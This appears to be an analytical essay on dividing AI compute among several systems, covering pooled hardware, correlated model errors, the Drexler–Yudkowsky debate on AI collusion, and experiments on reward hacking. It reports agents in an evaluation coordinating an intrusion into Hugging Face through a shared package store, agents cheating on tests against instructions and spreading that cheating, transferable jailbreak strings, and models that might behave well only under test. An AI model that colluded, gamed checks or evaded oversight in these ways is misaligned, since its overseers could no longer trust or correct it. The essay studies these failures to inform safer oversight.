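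The agents seem to have spent most of their effort working alone. Each sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message sent. Reading messages would add to the effort spent on coordination if many agents received each one, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tokens the agents read.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems it tried. Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated that these tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The actual cost may be quite different, since OpenAI used an unreleased model.

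It is unclear how much the size of the team mattered. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents, passed the best ideas from one group to another, and switched to an improved version of the model partway through. Nobody has reported giving the same model and hints to a smaller team. *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026) reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave the 10,000 agents at most 10 percent of the credit. If Brown is right, a system with a quarter of the agents but an equally good model might have solved the problem too.

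Smaller teams have also done substantial work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. Each of four systems sharing a data centre could run many teams of that size at once.

### Sharing machines through one queue

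An owner can keep several systems separate and still run them on a shared pool of machines. This helps because demand is uneven. When each system has its own machine, one machine may have a long queue while another is idle.

Suppose each of four machines finishes 10 tasks an hour on average and receives 8. If tasks arrive at random and vary in length in the way that standard queueing theory assumes, the average time from arrival to completion is

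1 / (tasks finished per hour when busy − tasks arriving per hour)

That comes to half an hour, of which 6 minutes is work and 24 is waiting. One machine four times as fast could finish 40 tasks an hour and would receive 32, so the average time per task would fall to an eighth of an hour, or 7.5 minutes. The total hardware and total work are the same in both cases.

The fast machine is unrealistic for a single stream of text, because four times as many chips may not speed it up at all. A better comparison is four ordinary machines that take tasks from one shared queue. Each task still needs 6 minutes of work, but it waits only until any of the four is free. The average time to finish a task, including the wait, is then about 10.5 minutes, so sharing the queue provides most of the gain without a faster machine.

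Pooling saves much less time when the machines are less busy. If each machine received only 2 tasks an hour, the average would be 7.5 minutes with separate machines and about 6 with a shared queue. Pooling also can't increase the total work done by machines that are always busy. It works best for copies of one model, since a machine that serves several models must keep all their weights in memory or spend time loading them.

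Systems can also take turns using the whole site. A system whose permanent share covers only 250 agents could then run a thousand for an hour. Each small system can thus act like the concentrated one for short periods, provided the others can wait.

Taking turns doesn't recover any training compute. If four models take equal turns training on the whole Atlanta site over three months, each still gets about 17 times GPT-4's training compute, instead of the 70 times a single model would get by training for the full three months. But the first model would be ready after about three weeks, and the later ones could use what researchers had learned in the meantime.

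### Training one base model together

Several owners can recover much of the capability lost by splitting training compute if they build a base model together. If four owners each have a quarter of the total compute and put 90 percent of their share into a shared model, that model gets 90 percent of the total. With the Chinchilla exponent, its reducible loss is about 2 percent higher than that of a model trained on all the compute, compared with 27 percent higher for four models trained separately. At fourfold annual growth in compute, the lag behind the model trained on all the compute falls from 12 months to less than one.

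Each owner then adapts a copy with the remaining 10 percent of its own budget. That is only 2.5 percent of the total, which may be too little now that developers get a growing share of their gains from post-training. If each owner kept half its budget for adaptation instead, the shared model's reducible loss would be 12 percent higher than the concentrated model's, and the shared model would lag 6 months behind.

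Sharing early training makes the models much more alike, as the experiments on late branching showed. A newer method might reduce how much they need to share. Asaria and colleagues run AI research agents that studied "growth", training a small model first and building a larger one from it. One group of agents found that growth took about 30 percent less compute than training the large model from scratch to the same quality, even counting the small model's training. Other groups that tested the idea did not all agree. If the result holds up, four owners could pay for one small model together and each grow it separately, but the four large models would still inherit any mistakes the small one had learned.

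### Training across distant sites

Owners with separate data centres don't have to move their chips to one place to train a model together. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their corrections to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups average their changes. With eight groups, the resulting model was as good as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication.

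Averaging works here because the copies start from the same weights and synchronize often. It fails for models trained separately from the start.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that the method can be used for larger models. Douillard and colleagues cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold by sending the changes in pieces while training continued. Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google found that DiLoCo's results remained predictable as models grew, and that a well-tuned version could beat ordinary training. Their models were far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

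Post-training by trial and error is easier to spread out, because much of the compute goes into the model's attempts at problems, and each attempt can run separately. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used contributors' machines around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. It started from a finished model by the Chinese company Alibaba, so the project showed that distant machines can improve a model together, but not whether they could build a frontier model from scratch.

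All of these methods produce one set of weights. They let several owners get the capability of a concentrated system, but they leave no separate models to check one another unless each owner then trains its own version.

### Joining separately trained modules

Another approach trains parts of a model separately and combines them afterwards. In FlexOlmo, which Weijia Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, each data owner starts from the same public model, adds a new module and trains it on private text. The public part stays fixed, which keeps the modules compatible. The owners can then combine them into one mixture-of-experts model without sharing their text or doing further joint training.

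The combined models had up to 37 billion weights and did 41 percent better than the public model on average across 31 kinds of task. They also beat an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the text at once with the same compute. A module's owner can withdraw it later.

That is useful for owners who know different things. It is less useful to an owner who wants four systems that can do the same work and catch one another's errors, because the modules specialise and share a public core. A fault in that core would affect every combination.

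### Who allocates the machines

Systems built on a common base share its faults, and pooling their hardware also puts them under a common controller, the person or program that decides which system runs next and for how long. That controller can slow down or switch off a system that is supposed to check the others, without changing its weights.

Asaria and colleagues run a population of about 10,000 research agents that share one pool of compute. Agents write proposals, a panel of three AI judges scores them, and the best receive compute. One person, called the mayor, sets the size of the pool and decides which groups may apply for what. The mayor never tells an agent what to study, but any research that needs much compute depends on the mayor's decisions. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared this arrangement with others on a matched budget.

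Shared machines can also connect systems that their owner meant to keep apart. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They used these messages to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Giving each system its own storage and network would remove some such channels, but the systems would still depend on whoever allocates the chips.

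An owner can reduce that dependence by pooling only part of the hardware. In the queueing example, two pairs of machines, each with its own queue and controller, would finish a task in about 17 minutes on average, compared with 10.5 minutes with a single queue and 30 minutes with no sharing. One controller's failure would then stop only half the machines.

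## How much safety is left when the systems share faults

A failed controller can stop every system that depends on it. How much that matters depends on how many systems must fail to cause a disaster. Suppose an owner has three systems and each fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If a disaster requires all three to fail, its chance is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If one failure is enough, its chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. Compared with using a single system that fails equally often, splitting makes a disaster 100 times less likely if all three must fail, but nearly three times as likely if one failure is enough.

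### Which dangers need every system to fail

Checking is the main case where harm happens only if every system fails. If three systems review a piece of code and any of them can block it, a dangerous fault gets through only when all three miss it. The same goes for monitors that can each halt a suspicious action.

Theft and misuse are any-fail cases, meaning that a failure in any one system is enough to cause harm. Four sets of weights give a thief four targets, and someone who wants help making a weapon can ask each system in turn and needs only one to answer.

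One system that turns against its owner is enough to cause harm, unless the others would notice in time and could stop it. In that case, all of them have to fail before harm is done. Splitting compute makes it more likely that the others could stop it, because no system has more than its share of the hardware, but this doesn't help if they cooperate with it instead.

### The urn argument

One argument against splitting is that training a model is like drawing a ball from an urn. A few of the balls are black, and a black ball stands for a model that causes a catastrophe. Bostrom used the same image for new inventions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If a fraction q of the balls is black, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in S draws is 1 − (1 − q)^S. With q at 1 percent, an owner who trains four models instead of one raises the chance from 1 percent to 3.9 percent.

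The arithmetic is right, but four models often amount to fewer than four independent draws. Four copies of a finished model count as one draw. Four models that one team trains with the same method on the same text may be close to one, since whatever makes one of them dangerous is probably in the others too. An owner who concentrates compute also makes more than one draw over time, because there will be a successor to train next year.

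Smaller models may also be less likely to be black balls. If each model in a four-way split is a quarter as likely to cause a catastrophe as the single large one, the total risk stays about the same. A quarter-sized model is roughly as capable as the leading developers' models from some months earlier, which people have already used without a catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring, though a new model with different training could still behave differently. The urn argument therefore seems strongest against several highly capable models trained in different ways, which unfortunately would also make the best checkers.

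### The beta-factor model

Real systems rarely fail independently. Reliability engineers often describe the overlap with the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, applied to safety equipment on oil and gas installations. A fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that strike the whole group at once, and the rest strike one component at a time. If each of S systems fails with probability p, then approximately

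chance that all fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)^S

chance that any fails = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^S

The table gives the results for three systems that each fail 10 percent of the time. The middle row applies to a majority vote.

| | Independent failures | 30 percent of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 3.0% | 10% |
| At least two fail | 2.8% | 4.4% | 10% |
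| At least one fails | 27% | 22% | 10% |

With β at 30 percent, all three systems are about 30 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared part, βp, so adding more systems hardly helps. A hundred systems would still all fail together 3 percent of the time. Halving β would halve that risk.

When a single system's failure is enough to cause harm, shared faults lower the risk because the systems tend to fail together, and so on fewer occasions. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, proved more generally that errors that tend to occur together do less harm than independent ones when each further error adds less damage than the last, and more harm when it adds more.

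The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every system fail. Some causes would affect only two out of three, so the model is probably too pessimistic about large and varied groups. β is also hard to estimate. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six installations and recommended values between 11 and 20 percent, whereas a 2013 industry handbook had used 5 to 7 percent. If engineers can underestimate β by that much for valves and gas detectors, an owner of AI systems shouldn't trust a low estimate.

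### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. By the 1980s engineers were using pairs of programs in safety equipment. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

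In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

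Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Being taught together can't explain the overlap, since every common fault in the first analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual faults but leaves the common ones.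 The same could happen with AI models if developers run similar tests before releasing them.

Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The main finding has held up when repeated with AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents based on 23 models and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

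Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language did little to prevent this. When two programs in different languages each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same tests more than half the time.

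Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a majority vote failed 131 times per million on average, compared with 387 times for a single program. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst group of three failed 419 times per million, about as often as a typical faulty program. Voting protected well against a fault in one program but hardly at all against the mistake that many of them shared.

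### How similar language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

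Random choice is a low standard because one wrong option often looks more plausible than the rest, and even two people who had never met might both choose it. But an owner who relies on several models to catch each other's mistakes has the same problem whatever causes the overlap.

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate. Among the 71 models, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about 2 points higher when they had the same developer. In the larger set, the same advantage in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer about 7, and a shared basic architecture about 8.

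Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore used

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

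which is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, this similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and their first analysis suggested that a different network design may not be enough to avoid it.

Models also judge similar models leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that this is partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

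As models improve, their mistakes become more similar, but they can still fail together less often because they make fewer mistakes in total. Beaumaster and Schrater measured how often three copies of a model all misread what a teammate was doing. Going from GPT-5.4-mini to the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 cut the error rate of one copy from 32 percent to 11 percent. The chance that all three copies were wrong fell from 16 percent to 9 percent. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4 percent to 0.15 percent. By this measure, three copies of the stronger model were worth only about 1.1 independent observers, compared with 1.6 for the weaker one, but the stronger group was still safer. An owner who splits training compute should expect smaller models that make more mistakes but share a smaller fraction of them.

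### Pairs from the same family and from different ones

The chance of a joint error between two models follows an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used to study how often both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

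The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. When the error rates are equal and low, ρ has nearly the same effect as β.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. To judge whether a model accepted a claim, they used both its text and probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. A β of 30 percent is therefore about right for errors of this kind. It would be far too low for copies of one model, because the results for Claude Opus 5.5 imply a β of about 80 percent.

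However, lower correlation did not reliably make joint errors rarer. With the same type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9 percent. With another type, the figure was higher for different families, at 8.9 percent against 8.4. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. An owner would gain more by choosing accurate models than by choosing models from different families.

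Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The owner asks each model whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that answers yes to both is wrong about one of them, so two models that do this share an error. The test misses models that get the comparison backwards both times, because their answers are consistent.

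### Votes and alarms

A majority vote and an alarm that any one model can raise can give very different results with the same models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model answered 90.5 percent correctly and a majority vote 84.3 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

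The majority vote scored almost ten points higher than the 15 models' average of about 75 percent, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. The vote lost to the best model partly because many of the voters were much weaker. An owner who divides a budget evenly would have models of similar strength, so the vote would probably compare better with the best of them.

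The 98.4 percent figure matters to an owner who has people investigate every disagreement. A wrong answer would then escape notice only if all 15 models agreed on it, which could have happened on at most 1.6 percent of the questions. But all 15 were right on only 31 percent, so people would have had to investigate at least two thirds of the questions, far more than with a few accurate models.

If the models had erred independently at their actual rates, all 15 would have been wrong on less than one question in a billion. They were all wrong on five of the 305 questions. One of those five depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and another was ambiguous. Adding models can't fix faults like these, because every model receives the same flawed task. Ron and colleagues similarly traced some shared faults to an unclear part of the specification.

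Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated how shared judgments among models can harm job applicants. Each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the models weren't necessarily wrong about all of them.

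### Shared mistakes and shared goals

These measurements mostly concern models that got something wrong while apparently trying to get it right. Reviewers that share a mistake fail to notice the fault. Bad goals are a different danger, because reviewers that share them may notice a fault and let it through anyway.

An error rate and a probability of bad goals also mean different things. If a model is wrong on 10 percent of questions, its owner can measure that rate by asking it thousands of them. A 10 percent chance that a model has bad goals describes the owner's uncertainty about the whole model. If three reviewers all miss a fault in 0.1 percent of decisions, the chance of at least one joint miss over 1,000 decisions is 63 percent. A 0.1 percent chance that all three have bad goals doesn't grow with the number of decisions, but if they do have bad goals, every decision is at risk.

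Testing also reveals much less about goals. A model with bad goals might behave well whenever it seems to be under test, and three such models would then show no shared failures. Even without deception, rare failures are hard to study. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. An owner would have to wait for joint failures that almost never happen, and could not accept even one that was catastrophic.

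The evidence on factual errors is still somewhat relevant to goals. Models from different companies share faults, perhaps because they learn from much of the same public text, and they could pick up undesirable aims from that text too. But developers shape a model's behaviour largely in post-training, with their own data and rules, so goals might overlap less between companies than factual errors do. Goals might also overlap more, if every company's method rewards the same bad habit, such as appearing to succeed at a task without doing it. The measurements make full independence hard to believe, but they can't give a value of β for goals.

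Safeguards against misuse are an intermediate case, and there is direct evidence that they share faults. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of nonsensical text that made small open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on commercial chatbots from other companies, although much more often on some than on others.

Splitting compute among copies of one model gives the least protection, because the copies have the same weights and so presumably the same goals, though different instructions can make them behave differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) points out that few of the agents involved in the intrusion into Hugging Face refused to take part. This was only one incident, but it shows that even among hundreds of similar agents, there may not be enough that object.

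### The price of independence

Training the systems separately from different random starting points uses the most compute and makes them differ the least. To make them more independent, the owner has to change what they learn from, who trains them or how.

Training each model on different text is easy when text is plentiful but impossible when it is scarce. At the best balance between model size and training text, each model in a four-way split trains on half as much text as the single large model would, so giving each model its own text would require twice as much in total. The benefit is also uncertain, because none of the studies of shared errors varied the training text by itself.

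An owner could instead use models from different developers. These models differ in both data and methods, and the developers have already paid for the training. But the owner then depends on outside companies, and their models may be less accurate. Suppose two models from one family each accept 10 percent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. They both accept the same false claim 4.2 percent of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with ρ at 0.26, lowers this to 3.3 percent. The benefit disappears if the replacement accepts more than about 15 percent of false claims.

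The same calculation applies to an owner who deliberately trains one model with a second-best method. It also shows that the capability lost in a split can easily cancel the safety gained. In the middle estimate of that loss, halving a model's training compute nearly doubled its chance of failing at each step of a long task. If its errors as a reviewer grew as much, a 10 percent error rate would become 19 percent, which would more than cancel the benefit of choosing a different family.

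An owner with many models to choose from can do better by picking ones that differ from each other. Tieman and Markou estimated how differently 38 models produce text by testing how well a compression program could shorten their answers together. They chose the groups of five that differed most on this measure. In a majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups that were equally capable. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not bring the same benefit. The method needs no answer key and little compute, but it has so far worked only on questions with definite answers, and Tieman and Markou have not tested it on agents.

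Some forms of independence require no extra training. Knight and Leveson mention earlier work in which engineers wrote two separate specifications and compared them before anyone started programming. An owner could likewise have two people write the reviewers' instructions separately, so that an unclear sentence in one doesn't mislead every reviewer. Knight and Leveson also note that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them. For AI systems that might mean giving one review to a proof checker, a set of ordinary software tests or a person, none of which is likely to fail for the same reasons as a language model.

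## Whether separate systems restrain one another or collude

Even AI reviewers that notice every fault offer no protection if they collude against the people who set them to check one another. The best-known disagreement about whether people can prevent this is between Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

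### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler made his case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, and defended a revised version online in 2022. He considered question-answering systems far more capable than people, none of which could be trusted on its own. He argued that an owner could still get trustworthy answers by having some systems propose answers and others criticise them, as long as the systems didn't collude to deceive people.

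*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists conditions that make it easier or harder for AI systems to agree to collude. It revises an earlier list by the same author and adds limits on communication.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | How a designer could arrange it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| Effect of one defector | Small | Collusion collapses | Let any critic raise the alarm |
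| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Train proposers and critics for different roles |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few limited channels | Connect only the parts that need it |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, mostly unseen | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Extensive | Patchy | Tell each system only what its task requires |

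Drexler thinks developers would often choose the arrangements in the last column anyway, to get better answers.

The most important condition is probably whether a single defector can expose a deception. Suppose five critics check each answer, and each would go along with a deception half the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can expose it, the deception survives only 3 percent of the time. If a majority can push it through, it survives 50 percent of the time, even with 101 critics.

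Splitting a data centre among four long-running agents meets few of Drexler's conditions. There are only four agents, they may be copies of one model, and they remember what the others have done. His proposal is much closer to a large organisation in which AI systems draft plans, people choose among the plans, and specialised systems carry them out or monitor the work.

He also addressed a worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and collude without communicating, because each expects the others to reason as it does. He replied that systems that clever would also infer that some of the others are different and have the job of catching them, so they would recognise deception as risky or infeasible.

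### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, people are foolish to expect a contest they designed to stop them. Each entity could model how the others think and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join such a deal because they can't predict these systems well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky added, they could negotiate with a single system and wouldn't need several.

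Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, and that talk of generic "smart entities" doesn't provide one. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would contain a defector, but doubted that current training methods could produce such a set before a disaster.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so describing a different arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. One reader objected that this standard doesn't help developers, who have to judge which arrangements are likely to work, and added that copies of one model may have no reason to expose each other. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling and said that for some purposes an owner should treat several copies as a single source of information.

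The reader is right that the claim is too weak to settle whether four particular systems will collude, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle that either. It gives a reason to expect collusion among systems far smarter than people, without showing at what level of ability collusion becomes likely. Another commentator agreed with Drexler about large, carefully designed groups and with Yudkowsky about unconstrained contests between two very capable systems, which seems sensible.

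### When exposing a plot pays better than joining it

Yudkowsky argues that even systems with dissimilar goals can gain from a deal, as long as their goals aren't exact opposites. A commenter objected that two systems that each want to remake the world in their own way are in a zero-sum contest, so any alliance between them would be temporary.

Another commenter answered this in replies that Yudkowsky endorsed. Suppose each system values controlling the world at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If two of them overpower humanity and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. If they fail to cooperate and people switch both off, each gets 0. Both therefore expect to do better by cooperating, even though one will lose the toss. The contest is zero-sum only if each system values the other's victory at −1, which makes the coin toss worth 0 on average, the same as being switched off. An alliance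 would also still harm humanity if it lasted only until humanity had lost.

This example leaves out an outcome that Drexler's design depends on, in which one system exposes the others and people keep using it. A system does better by exposing the plot if it values staying in service more than its expected share of control. Suppose 20 systems would share control equally, and each thinks that each of the other 19 has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping quiet. The plot then has a 14 percent chance of success (0.9¹⁹), so each system's expected share is about 0.7 percent of full control. If the systems are certain that the others will keep quiet, that share rises to 5 percent.

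Most of Drexler's conditions make the systems less sure that they can rely on one another, but Yudkowsky in effect expects systems that intelligent to become sure anyway.

The systems' goals matter just as much. A system whose only goal is to answer the question in front of it gains nothing from a share of the world, and Drexler argued in the Future of Humanity Institute report that many useful tasks are limited in this way. But a system with unlimited ambitions may value even 0.7 percent of everything more than any reward people could offer. It would also have to believe that people would keep their promise to deliver the reward.

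Another way to discourage collusion is to give the systems opposite goals. Yudkowsky conceded that if two systems had exactly opposite goals, one might have a reason to defect, but he thought that creating such a pair would take far more control over goals than current training allows. A developer can reward a critic for every fault it finds in another system's work, but the critic may still come out of training with a goal other than earning that reward.

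### Whether weaker systems are useful enough

Yudkowsky found it quite believable that fairly weak systems could fail to cooperate with each other. He asked what people could do with such systems that would prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

Drexler said AI systems could excel at limited tasks in engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences with simulated attacks. People could use them to build strong defences before more dangerous systems arrive. Defenders would move first and could commit far more resources than a later attacker.

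Yudkowsky thought a safer approach, though still very unlikely to succeed, was to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. AI systems that watch each other for deception have to reason about other minds and about how to deceive them. This is a drawback of mutual checking, although a monitor with no knowledge of deception would be of little use.

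Dividing training compute among four models sets each back nearly seven months in the middle estimate, about the interval in Yudkowsky's question. Splitting therefore makes the systems less able to coordinate in the way he feared, but it also gives their owner less time to use them before someone else builds a stronger system.

Drexler's argument depends on an owner who can control what each system knows and whom it can contact, and who acts when a critic reports a problem. Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems that have far-reaching goals and can predict one another well despite those controls. Each argument may hold for systems at a different level of ability.

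### A model of restraint

Exposing a rogue system helps only if someone can stop it. The essay *"Redundant" AI alignment* models when the other systems can stop it by acting together.

If M equally capable systems act together, their strength relative to a single rogue is

M^(1 − c)

where c measures the coordination cost. When c is 0, nothing is lost and nine systems are nine times as strong as one. When c is 1, a group is no stronger than one of its members.

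| Systems acting together | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 99 | 99 | 31 | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Attack may also be easier than defence, because a rogue can hide its intentions and choose its moment. If attack is k times easier, the group must be more than k times as strong as the rogue. Nine systems with c at 0.5 are three times as strong as the rogue, so they fail if attack is more than three times easier than defence. In a four-way split, only three systems can restrain the fourth, and they fail if attack is more than 1.7 times easier. With c at 0.5, the owner needs four times as many systems to restrain the rogue each time the attacker's advantage doubles.

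Nobody has measured c or k for AI systems trying to stop one another. The essay's guesses centre on a c of 0.5 and on attack being 2.7 times easier than defence. At those values, nine equal systems are only just strong enough.

Unequal capability can remove the protection. If one of ten systems has a quarter of the group's total capability and the other nine share the rest equally, the strong one is three times as capable as each of the others. With c at 0.5, the nine together can only match it, even if attack is no easier than defence.

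The essay simulates this with capabilities drawn at random. It assumes that improvements multiply a system's capability, so initial differences grow. Early on, when the systems haven't diverged much, having ten of them keeps the chance of a catastrophe at or below 15 percent with 95 percent confidence. Later, when their capabilities have spread out, a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent remains quite likely even with 200 systems.

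One owner can prevent inequality between the systems more easily than several rivals can, by giving every system the same share of compute and the same improvements. But pooling the hardware can make them unequal again. If the systems take turns using the whole site, the one running has all the compute during its turn, leaving none for the systems meant to restrain it.

The model also assumes that only one system turns against its owner. If two of ten collude and coordinate as well as the rest, the other eight are only twice as strong as the pair. A minority can even win if it coordinates better. If three copies of one model collude and lose no strength to coordination, they have a strength of 3, while the other seven systems, with c at 0.5, have a strength of only 2.6.

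### Cheating that spreads between agents

Drexler and Yudkowsky had few relevant experiments to draw on in 2022. The largest set since then concerns reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

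Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents from trying to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which the system marked as accepted if they passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

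In one experiment, rejecting a cheat didn't undo the harm of showing it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Seeing it may have made cheating seem more acceptable and also shown them how to do it, since honest code always failed and the cheat worked.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and left the submissions unlabelled. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

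This is weaker than collusion, because nothing suggests that the agents shared a plan or wanted to protect one another. But the result may be just as bad for an owner who relies on them to check each other's work, and the agents don't need superhuman intelligence to produce it.

Some of the results support Drexler. When agents could see one cheater's unlabelled work, 61 of 80 cheated. A single warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Once it had, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. Drexler's idea of using critics without memories also did fairly well. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record.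 When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

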